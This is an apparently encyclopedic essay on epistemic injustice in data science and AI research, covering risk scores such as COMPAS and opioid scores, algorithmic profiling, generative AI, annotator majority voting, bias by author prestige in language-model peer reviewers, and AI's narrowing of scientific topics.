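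Huntington describes interviews about beluga whales in which Alaskan hunters unexpectedly began discussing beavers. Huntington wondered whether to change the subject, but an elder explained that beavers dam the streams where salmon spawn, and belugas eat salmon. A fixed questionnaire about whales would probably not have included beavers. A conversation can thus produce a new hypothesis, but someone would still have to test whether the dams affect belugas.

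Such examples can't show how often patient involvement improves results, because few studies compare similar projects with and without it. Researchers are also more likely to describe cases in which something changed. Changing a design does not always improve it, and patients may disagree with one another or prefer a less reliable measure.

A 2014 review by Juan Pablo Domecq and colleagues found that involvement was feasible in many kinds of research but took extra time and money. Some of the extra work falls on volunteers. In Canada, an ethics board must include at least one community member to approve research on people. According to *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* (Clairmont, Doerksen and colleagues, 2025), members may have to read several protocols of hundreds of pages before each meeting. University staff can count this work towards promotion,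 but community members usually do it unpaid.

These demands affect who takes part. Clairmont and colleagues report that community members are often white, older and highly educated, and that many are retired professionals whom existing members already know. These community members may know little about the lives of the people in the studies they review. Paying members and advertising the positions could help, but the reading would still discourage people with little free time.

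Involvement can also be tokenistic, with researchers inviting people mainly to satisfy a requirement. Studies of American ethics boards have found that community members often see checking consent forms as their main or only job. Slaven, a Canadian community member, recalled asking fewer questions as she came to identify with the professionals, and wondered whether she had lost her outsider's perspective. Experience helped her follow the discussion, but it may also have made her less likely to notice what the others took for granted.

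A better test of involvement is whether researchers change their plans in response to what people tell them, or explain why they didn't. From 2005 to 2008, a trial in Vancouver gave heroin-assisted treatment to people with opioid addiction. After a year, participants had three months to switch to the available alternatives, which had already failed them. Some of them formed an association and, in 2013, published recommendations for future trials. Despite these recommendations, the next trial in the same neighbourhood also offered its participants only conventional treatment once it ended, though the researchers may have lacked the money or legal permission to continue the trial treatment.

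## Applying the concepts to data science systems

Participants in a trial can ask the researchers why they ignored a recommendation, but people are less likely to get an answer when an institution relies on software that nobody present can explain. Philosophers have therefore extended the concepts of epistemic injustice to systems that score people, choose what they see online, or generate text and images. This is not straightforward, because Fricker defined these wrongs in terms of prejudice and unfair exclusion among people.

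### Decisions that people cannot contest

The most general argument comes from Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*. It concerns statistical models and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque when a person cannot reasonably follow how it works. The cause may be its complexity, or a company may keep the details secret. The argument has six steps:

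1. A person's dignity depends partly on being able to understand what happens to them and having others take their word seriously.
2. Many data science systems are opaque to the people they affect, and sometimes even to employees of the companies that make them.
3. These people therefore struggle to find mistakes in a result or argue against it.
4. Institutions often treat the result as more credible than anything these people say.
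5. If this wrongly lowers their standing as knowers, it harms them even if they lose nothing else.
6. The harm is an injustice if they suffer it because of their subordinate position.

Symons and Alvarado use the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris* to show how someone can be wronged as a knower without losing anything else. A teacher assumes that Chris, a Black pupil, comes from a broken home, and gives him extra help. When he tells her that he lives with both parents in a house they own, she doesn't believe him. Her disbelief wrongs him, even though he benefits from her attention.

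Symons and Alvarado concede that if software judges better than a person, the person should defer to it and suffers no epistemic harm by doing so. Accuracy does less to answer their concern about understanding, because even a correct score can leave someone unable to find out why an institution turned them down.

The main example is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The score depends partly on a questionnaire, some of which an evaluator fills in. Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and concluded that one question had probably raised his score unfairly. His supervisor agreed and wrote asking for a reassessment, but nothing changed. The company that makes COMPAS treated the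 weight of each question as a trade secret. A defendant who wants to see such evidence often has to convince a judge that it could be necessary to the case, which is difficult without having seen it.

Symons and Alvarado consider this a hermeneutical injustice to Rodriguez, because he could not understand what had been done to him. They add that the supervisor suffered a testimonial harm, since officials gave the score more credibility than they gave the supervisor, who knew Rodriguez. The board and Rodriguez's lawyer did not understand the system either, but Symons and Alvarado do not count this as an injustice because the decision was not about them.

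The case shows that Rodriguez had no effective way to challenge the score, but it fits Fricker's categories less well. He had the concepts he needed to say that an answer was wrong and that the question carried too much weight. He lacked information about the weights, and Fricker distinguishes missing information from missing concepts. Officials may also have discounted the supervisor's letter because they trusted numbers, not because they were prejudiced against prison staff. Prejudice against prisoners could have affected Rodriguez's own treatment, but the case does not establish this. Symons and Alvarado also acknowledge that no one outside the company can confirm that he identified the right question.

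They also argue that injustices like this one are specific to data-driven technology, because no amount of education could make some systems understandable. That may be true of very complex models, but in a footnote they attribute the injustice Rodriguez suffered to trade secrecy, which a court or legislature could remedy by requiring disclosure.

### A patient's word against a risk score

In July 2020 an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still ill. Staff told her that her chart contained very high scores from software that uses prescription records to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Kathryn said she had never misused drugs, but the hospital did not change its decision, and pharmacies also refused to serve her.

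Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, argues that this was a testimonial injustice. Pozzi thinks doctors have come to treat the score as a sign of whether a patient is trustworthy. The score is supposed to help start a conversation with the patient, but doctors may rely on it too heavily because they cannot see how the software produced it and could face legal action if the authorities decide they prescribe too much.

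Pozzi accepts that doctors may distrust a patient for good reason. A doctor who trusts a faulty score in good faith resembles Fricker's philosopher who mistook an ethicist for a medic. Kathryn's case meets Fricker's definition only if prejudice plays a part, and stigma about addiction is a plausible source of it. Once a doctor suspects addiction, the patient's denial may sound like what an addict would say, so the score can lead the doctor to discount testimony that might correct it.

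In *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi argues that these systems can also cause hermeneutical injustice. If hospitals and pharmacies act on the software's score, its output in effect defines what counts as a risk of addiction, and patients and doctors have little say in the definition. Pozzi calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Pozzi's case is closer to Fricker's idea than Rodriguez's is, because it concerns who shapes a concept. But a doctor who still uses the ordinary concept of addiction can recognize that a patient with a high score is not addicted, so the software has replaced the concept only where people no longer ask whether the patient is addicted.

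### People who cannot compare experiences

Carmita Wood came to understand what had happened to her by talking to other women. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling can prevent such conversations. Websites use personal data to predict what each person wants and show different people different things. People in a seminar know they all heard the same talk, but someone watching a recommended video doesn't know what the site recommended to others. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation "epistemic fragmentation".

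They describe three ways it can do harm. People may never form a concept because they don't discover that they share a problem. They may have a concept that never reaches those in charge, as when a social media company moderates posts using categories that users cannot change. Or they may know a concept but not realize that it applies to them.

Their best examples are of people who don't realize that a concept applies to them. A 2015 study found that Google showed fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs when a user's gender was set to female. A woman could understand sex discrimination and still not suspect it, because she couldn't see which advertisements men were shown. An American health-care algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients, because it used past spending on care as a measure of illness. The patients did not know about the algorithm, and scientists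 discovered the problem by running statistical checks.

In both examples people lacked facts rather than concepts. Milano and Prunkl explain that a missing concept can often be identified only in retrospect, so the claim that profiling stops concepts from forming is hard to test. They also acknowledge that the internet can have the opposite effect by helping people with a rare experience find one another. Patients with Long Covid named their illness on social media, which also uses profiling. Fragmentation is therefore most likely where people have no reason to compare what they see, as with job advertisements.

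### Systems that write and draw

Generative AI systems produce new text or images based on patterns in very large collections of existing ones. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes four kinds of injustice that these systems can cause. The table gives one of the paper's examples of each.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A system repeats claims from its training data that unfairly discredit people | In January 2023, testers asked ChatGPT for 100 false stories and it produced 80, including one that bereaved parents of victims of a school shooting were actors |
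| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People deliberately use a system to discredit others | Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for making racist propaganda with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator |
| Generative hermeneutical ignorance | A system misrepresents people because it lacks cultural understanding | Midjourney, an image generator, gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the broad smiles of modern American selfies |
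| Hermeneutical access injustice | A system gives people worse access to information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 gave a lower average death toll for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language |

These examples involve systems from 2023, so they are poor evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes. The testers had also asked ChatGPT for false stories, so their results do not show how it responded to people who wanted the truth.

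Some of the categories fit the older concepts better than others. The 4chan users resemble Ripley, whose deliberate deception Fricker does not count as epistemic injustice. The testimonial injustice would come from a person who sees their propaganda and then believes its targets less. The different death tolls are more like a distributive injustice, because the accuracy of the information people get depends on their language. The smiling warriors are historically implausible, but it is less clear whom they have left unable to understand or explain an experience.

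*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which a culture's distinctive concepts fall out of use because people rely on AI systems that favour more common ones. Mollema focuses mainly on large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and are trained mostly on Western data. The Akan people of Ghana, for example, have the concepts of *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as what gives life to the body, and reports that the answers used neither concept.

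One objection is that cultures have much in common, so a system trained on Western text will still cover many concepts used elsewhere. Mollema replies that the shared concepts will survive because they are common in the data, but unusual ones may be lost.

The reply is reasonable, but it does not show that anything is being erased. ChatGPT had no indication that an Akan person was asking, and Mollema concedes that it could probably define the words if asked. There is better evidence that these systems' answers reflect Western habits of thought. Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that GPT tended to group words by category, as people in Western countries do. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", someone who groups by category would pair bread with lettuce, while someone who thinks more about how things are used would pair bread with the oven. This finding does not show how such answers change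 the people who read them. To find out, researchers could follow Akan speakers over several years and compare those who often use chatbots with those who don't.

### Can software be prejudiced?

Prejudice in Fricker's sense involves a morally bad feeling about a group, and software has no feelings. Mollema does not credit AI systems with intentions, but calls them "quasi-knowers" because they process information and produce what look like statements.

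A scoring system can still behave somewhat like a prejudiced person. If a patient's score stays the same whatever she says, the system is as unresponsive to her evidence as Solomon was to the clever women at his university. Solomon, however, had a motive for ignoring the evidence, whereas the software may have no input for what she says.

A data science system can treat people unfairly even if its developers are not prejudiced. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, argues that machine learning systems respond best to whatever is common in their data, and calls this tendency "epistemic conformism". In an invented example, an Ethiopian man named Negasi applies for asylum in Germany, and an automated procedure rejects him although his story is true and he meets the requirements. The system might misjudge him if few earlier applications resembled his.

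An algorithm therefore cannot commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's original sense. But it can transmit the prejudice of people whose judgements are in its training data, or give a prejudiced official an excuse not to listen. On Anderson's wider, institutional view, an asylum office, though not its software, could commit testimonial injustice by rejecting true stories because they were unusual.

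### Who is responsible?

Calling the injustice institutional does not show who should have acted differently. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026), Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that developers, doctors and the managers who decide how doctors must use a medical AI system share control over it. Doctors may themselves be wronged as knowers if a hospital gives them no way to act on what they know about a patient. They may then be unable to justify the decision they have to announce to the patient.

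Responsibility therefore depends on what each person knew and could change. Kathryn's doctor would be to blame for not asking her about the score if there was time and the rules allowed it. If the doctor reasonably feared losing a medical licence for prescribing to her, more of the blame would belong to whoever made the rules. Developers would be responsible if they knew the score was often wrong for certain patients and didn't warn hospitals. A hospital that buys a score also has to decide how patients can correct it, since an individual doctor usually cannot change the software.

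### Deferring to a better instrument

A doctor does a patient no injustice by trusting a thermometer over his claim that he has no fever. Symons and Alvarado give an example in which software deserves less trust. A rival university offers an art historian a job, and her head of department tells the dean that losing her would be serious. The dean consults commercial software that ranks academics, which predicts no effect on the university's reputation, and lets her go. The dean has ignored an expert in favour of a less reliable source, because such software often overlooks exhibition catalogues and favours recent, highly cited papers, although recency and citations are poor measures of quality in art history.

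Symons and Alvarado call this a mild testimonial injustice because the head of department is the dean's subordinate. By Fricker's definition, it would be an honest mistake unless the dean was prejudiced, perhaps against the humanities. In either case, the university may lose a good scholar.

Even when software is more accurate than the person it assesses, the person's testimony may improve the estimate. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients misuse opioids, and that a score flags 80% of them and 10% of the other patients. A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 8, which raises the probability from 10% to 47%. Suppose also that half of the patients who misuse opioids deny it, as do all of the patients who don't. A denial then halves the odds. This is much weaker evidence than the flag, but if the two are independent, a doctor who considers both will put the probability at 31%. A doctor who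 ignores the denial after seeing the flag will stay at 47%, which is a worse estimate.

The patient may also know something that makes the score irrelevant, for example that a prescription in her record was for a sick pet. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a similar hypothetical case. A patient with suicidal thoughts asks for urgent help, but a model predicts a low risk, partly because of an old diagnosis, and the hospital sends the patient elsewhere. Urgent care may not be right for this patient, but a clinician should decide that after an examination.

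Patients may not get a fair hearing without software either. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* cites an earlier study by the same team, which found that doctors' notes contained more signs of doubt about Black patients' accounts than about white patients'. A well-tested score could protect some patients from such doubt, but it could also reproduce the doubt if developers trained it on those notes. Comparing doctors' decisions with and without the score would help show which happens, if researchers could later establish which patients had told the truth.

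### Bias, due process and epistemic injustice

People can already criticize these systems in other ways. They can call a system biased if it makes more mistakes about one group than another. They can also appeal to due process, the principle that people facing an official decision should know the case against them and have a chance to answer it.

Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Other researchers disputed their method, and the result depends on which measure of fairness one uses. Even if COMPAS had made mistakes equally often about both groups, Rodriguez still could not have checked his score. That was wrong mostly because it denied him due process. He was entitled to see how the score worked and to have someone consider his objection, whether or not anyone had wronged him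 as a knower.

The newer vocabulary adds more where there is no formal decision to appeal. A doctor who dismisses what a patient says may not violate any procedural right, because a medical consultation is not a hearing. People who see different job advertisements may never learn that they have anything to complain about. The idea that people need to compare experiences suggests a remedy an appeals process would not provide, such as letting outside researchers see which advertisements different groups receive. The vocabulary also explains why a patient might feel wronged even after a correct decision, if nobody considered what she said.

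Merely giving a familiar error a new name adds little. A false death toll, for example, is a factual mistake, and correcting it does not require a theory of hermeneutical injustice.

### Measuring epistemic unfairness

Ordinary fairness tests usually check a system's decisions at one time. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, want to measure how systems distribute credibility, attention and other epistemic goods over time. A professional network could promote good posts by men and women at the same rate, for example, and still concentrate authority in a few people, because those whose posts are seen attract more readers next time. Their basic formula is:

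deficit = | ideal condition − actual condition |

For testimonial injustice, the ideal is that a speaker's credibility equals their reliability. The formula takes the absolute difference between the two, so if a speaker has a reliability of 0.9 and a platform treats it as 0.6, the deficit is 0.3. Quaresmini and colleagues count such deficits as epistemic injustice when they are systematic and result from prejudice about identity, which the formula does not measure. The formula also does not distinguish between believing a speaker too little and believing them too much. Quaresmini and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of credibility excess to future work.

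They then borrow measures of inequality from economics. The Gini index, for instance, is the average difference between the amounts two randomly chosen people have, divided by twice the average amount. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people gain more of the total.

Fricker wants credibility to match the evidence, so equal credibility can be unjust. Suppose two users of a platform have a reliability of 0.9 and two have a reliability of 0.5. If the platform gives each user credibility equal to their reliability, nobody has a deficit, but the Gini index of credibility is 0.14. If it gives all four a credibility of 0.5, the index falls to 0, but the two most reliable users each have a deficit of 0.4. Someone who looked only at the index would prefer the second allocation, even though it treats two users unfairly.

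Quaresmini and colleagues also simulated a network of 100 users in two equal groups over 50 steps. Boosting the influence of randomly chosen users increased the overall inequality of attention, compared with a network left alone, more than boosting one group did. But boosting one group separated the groups much more, and most of the inequality measures did not show this, which is a good reason to use several. The simulation tracked attention and opinions rather than whether users got the credibility they deserved, so it does not show that anyone suffered an epistemic injustice.

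To apply the method to a real system, an auditor has to choose a measurable proxy for credibility or understanding. Quaresmini and colleagues warn that a poor choice could hide the harm, and accept that no proxy captures all of it. Measuring a credibility deficit also requires knowing how reliable the speaker is. Kathryn's reliability was itself in dispute, so an auditor would need separate evidence, such as later findings about how many patients with high scores had misused opioids.

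## Applying the concepts to AI research and to AI used in science

AI research produces knowledge, so it can leave people out at the same stages as ecology or medicine. To create an opioid risk score, for example, researchers had to decide that misuse was worth predicting, find records to learn from and convince reviewers that the result was good. Scientists in other fields also use AI to choose topics, analyse data and review papers, which may change whose views are considered in those fields.

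### What machine learning papers said they valued

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The study covered more than 3,500 sentences and recorded every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any need in society that the work might meet, and 98% did not mention that it could do harm. The share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled between the earlier and later years, to 79%.

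Birhane and colleagues argue that the field defines these values in ways that favour people who already have power. For example, a laboratory with more computers can more easily win a contest judged on performance. But a paper about a faster way to train a network may have no particular social use to discuss. Authors also write conference papers to suit what they think reviewers want, so the papers may not reflect what the authors cared about. The sample also ends just before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

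Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, using software to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for words that signal values. Computer vision researchers still stressed performance, generalizability and novelty in their abstracts. Across AI subfields, seven of the ten values tracked became more common, though researchers may only have become more explicit about their aims. Birhane and colleagues had also tried keyword searches and found that these missed values expressed more subtly.

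Neither study shows that people outside the field would have chosen different aims. Finding that out would require looking at who is missing from the field and what they do when they get the chance to choose.

### Where AI research is done

Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, counted papers at three major conferences by the income level of the countries where their authors worked. They divided each paper equally among its authors' institutions. The shares below come from their latest counts and exclude papers whose institutions they could not place, which were about a fifth of the NeurIPS papers.

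| Conference | High-income countries | Upper-middle-income countries | Lower-middle- and low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 73% | 25% | 1.3% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 70% | 29% | 1.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | 68% | 31% | 1.0% |

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report figures that show a mixed change, although they say the distribution has become more skewed. High-income countries' share of NeurIPS papers has fallen a lot from 94% in 2017. Almost all of the difference went to upper-middle-income countries, which include China. The two poorest groups, which include India and Nigeria and have nearly half the world's people, still have 1%, the same as in 2017.

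These figures are based on where researchers work, so a Nigerian researcher in California counts as American. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. AI research therefore includes more people from poorer countries than the table shows, although they may have to work on what their new employers want.

Research on AI's unfairness is also geographically concentrated. According to *Whose fairness?* (2026), 337 of the papers on AI bias in its sample (48.7%) had first authors in the United States, while 20 had first authors in India.

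Cost keeps many people from training large AI models. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that Meta used 30.84 million hours of processor time to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost more than $60 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours for a comparable model, or over $5 million at the same price. Much useful research needs no new large model, but a university that cannot afford to train one has to study models that other people designed.

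Travel is another obstacle. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) urges conferences not to require authors to attend in person, because travel from poorer countries is expensive and visas are hard to get. It gives no figures for how many people this keeps from attending. Moving a conference can make the journey easier for people with a paper to present, but they first need the time and equipment to write one. ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' count for that year includes no papers from low-income countries.

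*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) separates reviewers' bias against certain authors from their bias against papers that study languages other than English, whoever wrote them. For example, a reviewer might criticize a paper about Hausa, a West African language, for including no English results, but never ask for Hausa results in a paper about English. This would be epistemic exclusion of a topic. Asking for English results would be fair if the authors had claimed that their method worked for every language, so the study judges each review against the paper's aims.

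### Research on African languages

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and the amount of text in a language depends on much more than its number of speakers. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, point out that Javanese has over 69 million speakers but very little presence online, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers but a large presence. They classify 27% of the world's 7,613 living languages as "invisible giants", which means they are above the median for strength in daily life and below the median for online presence. The label is misleading, because many languages above the median for strength are still small.

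Masakhane, a volunteer research network founded in 2019, works on technology for African languages. In 2020 Wilhelmina Nekoto and other members described building translation systems with the help of people who spoke the languages but had no formal training in the field. These speakers helped collect texts, train systems and judge the translations. The network produced benchmarks, or standard tests, for more than 30 languages, and speakers evaluated the translations for about a third of those languages.

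In Hookway's terms, these speakers were participants in the inquiry as well as informants. A company could have paid the same people to translate sentences without asking what they wanted translated. Ajmani and colleagues criticize research in which marginalized people seem "worthy of being observed but not worthy of being observers". Masakhane is a practical alternative to such research.

The network also tested the common practice of training a system on English and then applying it to a language with little labelled data. In 2022 David Adelani and colleagues, working with Masakhane, had speakers of 20 African languages mark the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. They found that training on the best available language instead of English improved accuracy by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, though a researcher who doesn't know in advance which language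 will work best may gain less. Nobody could have measured this improvement without labelled data in African languages.

As in primatology, anyone with the right data could have made this discovery, but African researchers made it because they cared enough about the question to collect the data. The case supports the argument that excluding people narrows research and can make it less accurate, but not the stronger claim that outsiders could never have noticed the problem.

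Khanna and Li describe two injustices to speakers of neglected languages. They call it testimonial injustice when a model handles Swahili worse than English, because the system in effect treats the speaker as less reliable. A shortage of Swahili text explains the poor results without anyone's prejudice, so "distributive injustice" describes the problem better. Their example of hermeneutical injustice, taken from Nekoto and colleagues, is isiZulu text that lacks words for dinosaurs and evolution. Colonial and apartheid governments favoured English and Afrikaans, so marginalization plausibly explains the gap. But Fricker was concerned with people who cannot make sense of their own important experiences, and lacking a word for dinosaurs rarely causes that. The main harm is that isiZulu speakers find it harder to learn and discuss science in their own language.

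### When most annotators miss something

Many AI systems learn from examples labelled by people, called annotators. Developers often have several annotators label each example, then keep the majority's answer. This usually works well. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

The method fails when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose five people label 100 online posts as abusive or harmless. Ten posts are openly abusive, and another ten contain a coded insult that only annotator E recognizes, because E belongs to the group it targets.

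| Posts | Annotators A to D | Annotator E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly abusive | Abusive | Abusive | Abusive |
| 10 with a coded insult | Harmless | Abusive | Harmless |
| 80 harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

A model that learns the majority labels perfectly will score 100% when developers test it against those labels, but it will miss half of the abuse. The developers cannot discover this from the final dataset because it no longer contains E's answers.

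If the developers kept the individual answers, they would see that one annotator in five had called the coded posts abusive. That alone would not show that E was right, since a careless annotator could produce the same split. But careless mistakes tend to be scattered, and E objected to the same phrase every time. The developers could ask E why, or show the posts to more people from the group.

Annotators who don't know how a community ordinarily speaks can also see abuse where there is none. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when African Americans wrote them. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

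Other researchers have changed how models use disagreement among annotators. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's answers separately. On seven tasks it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels, so keeping the minority's answers did not reduce overall accuracy. In the same year, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets its operators choose a "jury" of people whose judgements it predicts. When people who moderate online discussions chose diverse juries, 14% of the system's decisions changed, which shows that the choice of annotators matters but not that every change was an improvement.

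Majority voting gives E the same weight as everyone else, so E suffers no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. But the rule discards relevant knowledge that E has and the others lack. Developers who have never encountered the problem have made an honest mistake. If E's group has explained the insult to the developers and they refuse to learn it, they come much closer to contributory injustice.

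### Language models as reviewers

Prestige affects human reviewers, as the finance paper with a Nobel laureate's name on it showed. Many reviewers now use language models. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these models had substantially altered up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, changing only the author details. They compared the scores each paper received when its author was listed at eight highly ranked universities and at eight lower-ranked ones. The table gives the results for papers that ICLR had rejected.

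| Model | Higher score with top university | Higher score with lower-ranked university | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Mistral Small | 14% | 4% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15% | 10% | 74% |
| QwQ 32B | 22% | 10% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 16% | 7% | 77% |
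| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Every model favoured the top universities, but the score usually stayed the same. The researchers also averaged all the scores a model might have given, weighted by the probability of each. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the top university 67% of the time and the other 29%. A difference of just 0.01 on a ten-point scale counted as a preference, so these percentages show how consistent the preference was, not its size. One review generated by Gemini cited an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a sign of possible "resource constraints".

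The effects of gender were smaller, and their direction varied. GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women's names. Gemini favoured men's names most clearly on rejected papers supposedly from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, while Mistral Small favoured women's names at the same university. Nearly all the models gave higher scores more often to senior scientists than to undergraduates, and every model gave them more often to authors with long publication records than to authors with none.

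Howell and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on ten papers from a leading journal, collecting 402,500 responses. They attributed each paper to an author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known universities nearby. As an editor, the model scored papers from the little-known universities about 1% lower. As a reviewer, it scored them 0.6% lower and recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with an average of 6.7%. Differences by gender or race alone were 0.3% or less. But relative to men, women fared worse at the little-known universities than at the famous ones, by 1.6 percentage points in recommended rejections.

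These effects are far smaller than the difference a Nobel laureate's name made to human reviewers. But the papers were already good enough for a leading journal, and a small penalty could matter more for a borderline paper. Howell and colleagues also had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure to 55% of the men and 31% of the women, compared with real American figures of 54% and 41%. A model can therefore associate men with more successful careers even if a similar model scores men's and women's papers almost equally.

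Tests published in 2026 gave conflicting results on whether the prestige of a paper's source affects AI reviews. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling two models that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by an average of 0.25 points, and telling them that it came from an obscure one lowered it by 0.72. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), whatever the affiliation, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large gave almost identical scores and were equally likely to spot errors. The choice of models and the wording of the cue could both explain the difference.

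A model that ignores prestige can still judge papers poorly. In the second of these tests, a model acting as editor agreed with the venue's real decisions 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, varying the writing instead of the author's name. Making the English sound more like a native speaker's had little effect on scores, although reviews praised the presentation slightly more often. This is encouraging for scientists who write in a second language. However, GPT-5.5 gave higher scores to papers rewritten in a more confident tone. The study does not show how the newer models respond to a famous university.

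Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities, which they think should be easier with a model than with a person because a model receives only the text it is given. But before they changed the titles and abstracts in their own experiment, GPT-4o mini could name who had really written six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. Hiding names may also not help unknown authors, because the model recommended rejection less often when a paper carried any author's name than when it carried none, and the penalty for a little-known university was too small to cancel this out.

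### More papers, fewer topics

AI can also affect which questions scientists in other fields pursue. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Software identified about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier.

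The team measured the range of topics with a language model that places papers on similar subjects close together in an abstract space. They took equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI, found the centre of each sample and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. The AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers were spread. The team's best explanation was that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding made little difference.

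Hao and colleagues' measurements do not establish their claim that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the AI papers could cover a narrower range while science as a whole covered just as much. The overall range would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from other topics. The rewards for using AI make that plausible, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

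Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration in a database of over 227 million works. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among other papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas. These ideas were more similar to each other than human papers in the same area were, and they stayed closer to the papers the models had started from.

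The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned of such narrowing in *Nature* in 2024. They compared it to growing a single crop, which is efficient but leaves a farm vulnerable to one pest. In a "monoculture of knowing", questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest, and scientists may believe they are exploring every possibility when they are exploring only those AI can test. In a "monoculture of knowers", scientists treat AI as an objective observer, or as a substitute for human participants, and so lose the variety of human standpoints.

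Messeri and Crockett's argument was conceptual. Later studies support its first half better than its second, because a concentration of topics does not show that anyone's standpoint has disappeared. But Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. If AI is doing work that newcomers used to do, fewer people may get a start in science. The junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, but they may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with.

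### A cost or an injustice

If astronomers neglect a question because there is little data on it, science may lose something, but nobody has been wronged as a knower. Most of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe could be of this kind, since their examples of neglected subjects are the origins of natural phenomena, on which data are scarce for everyone.

Other data are scarce because researchers or governments left some groups out. Most genetic studies have recruited people of European descent, and there is little isiZulu text online partly because governments promoted other languages. If scientists then choose topics by how much data they can find, they neglect the same groups again, even if none of them is prejudiced. On Irzık and Kurtulmuş's account, this too can be a distributive injustice.

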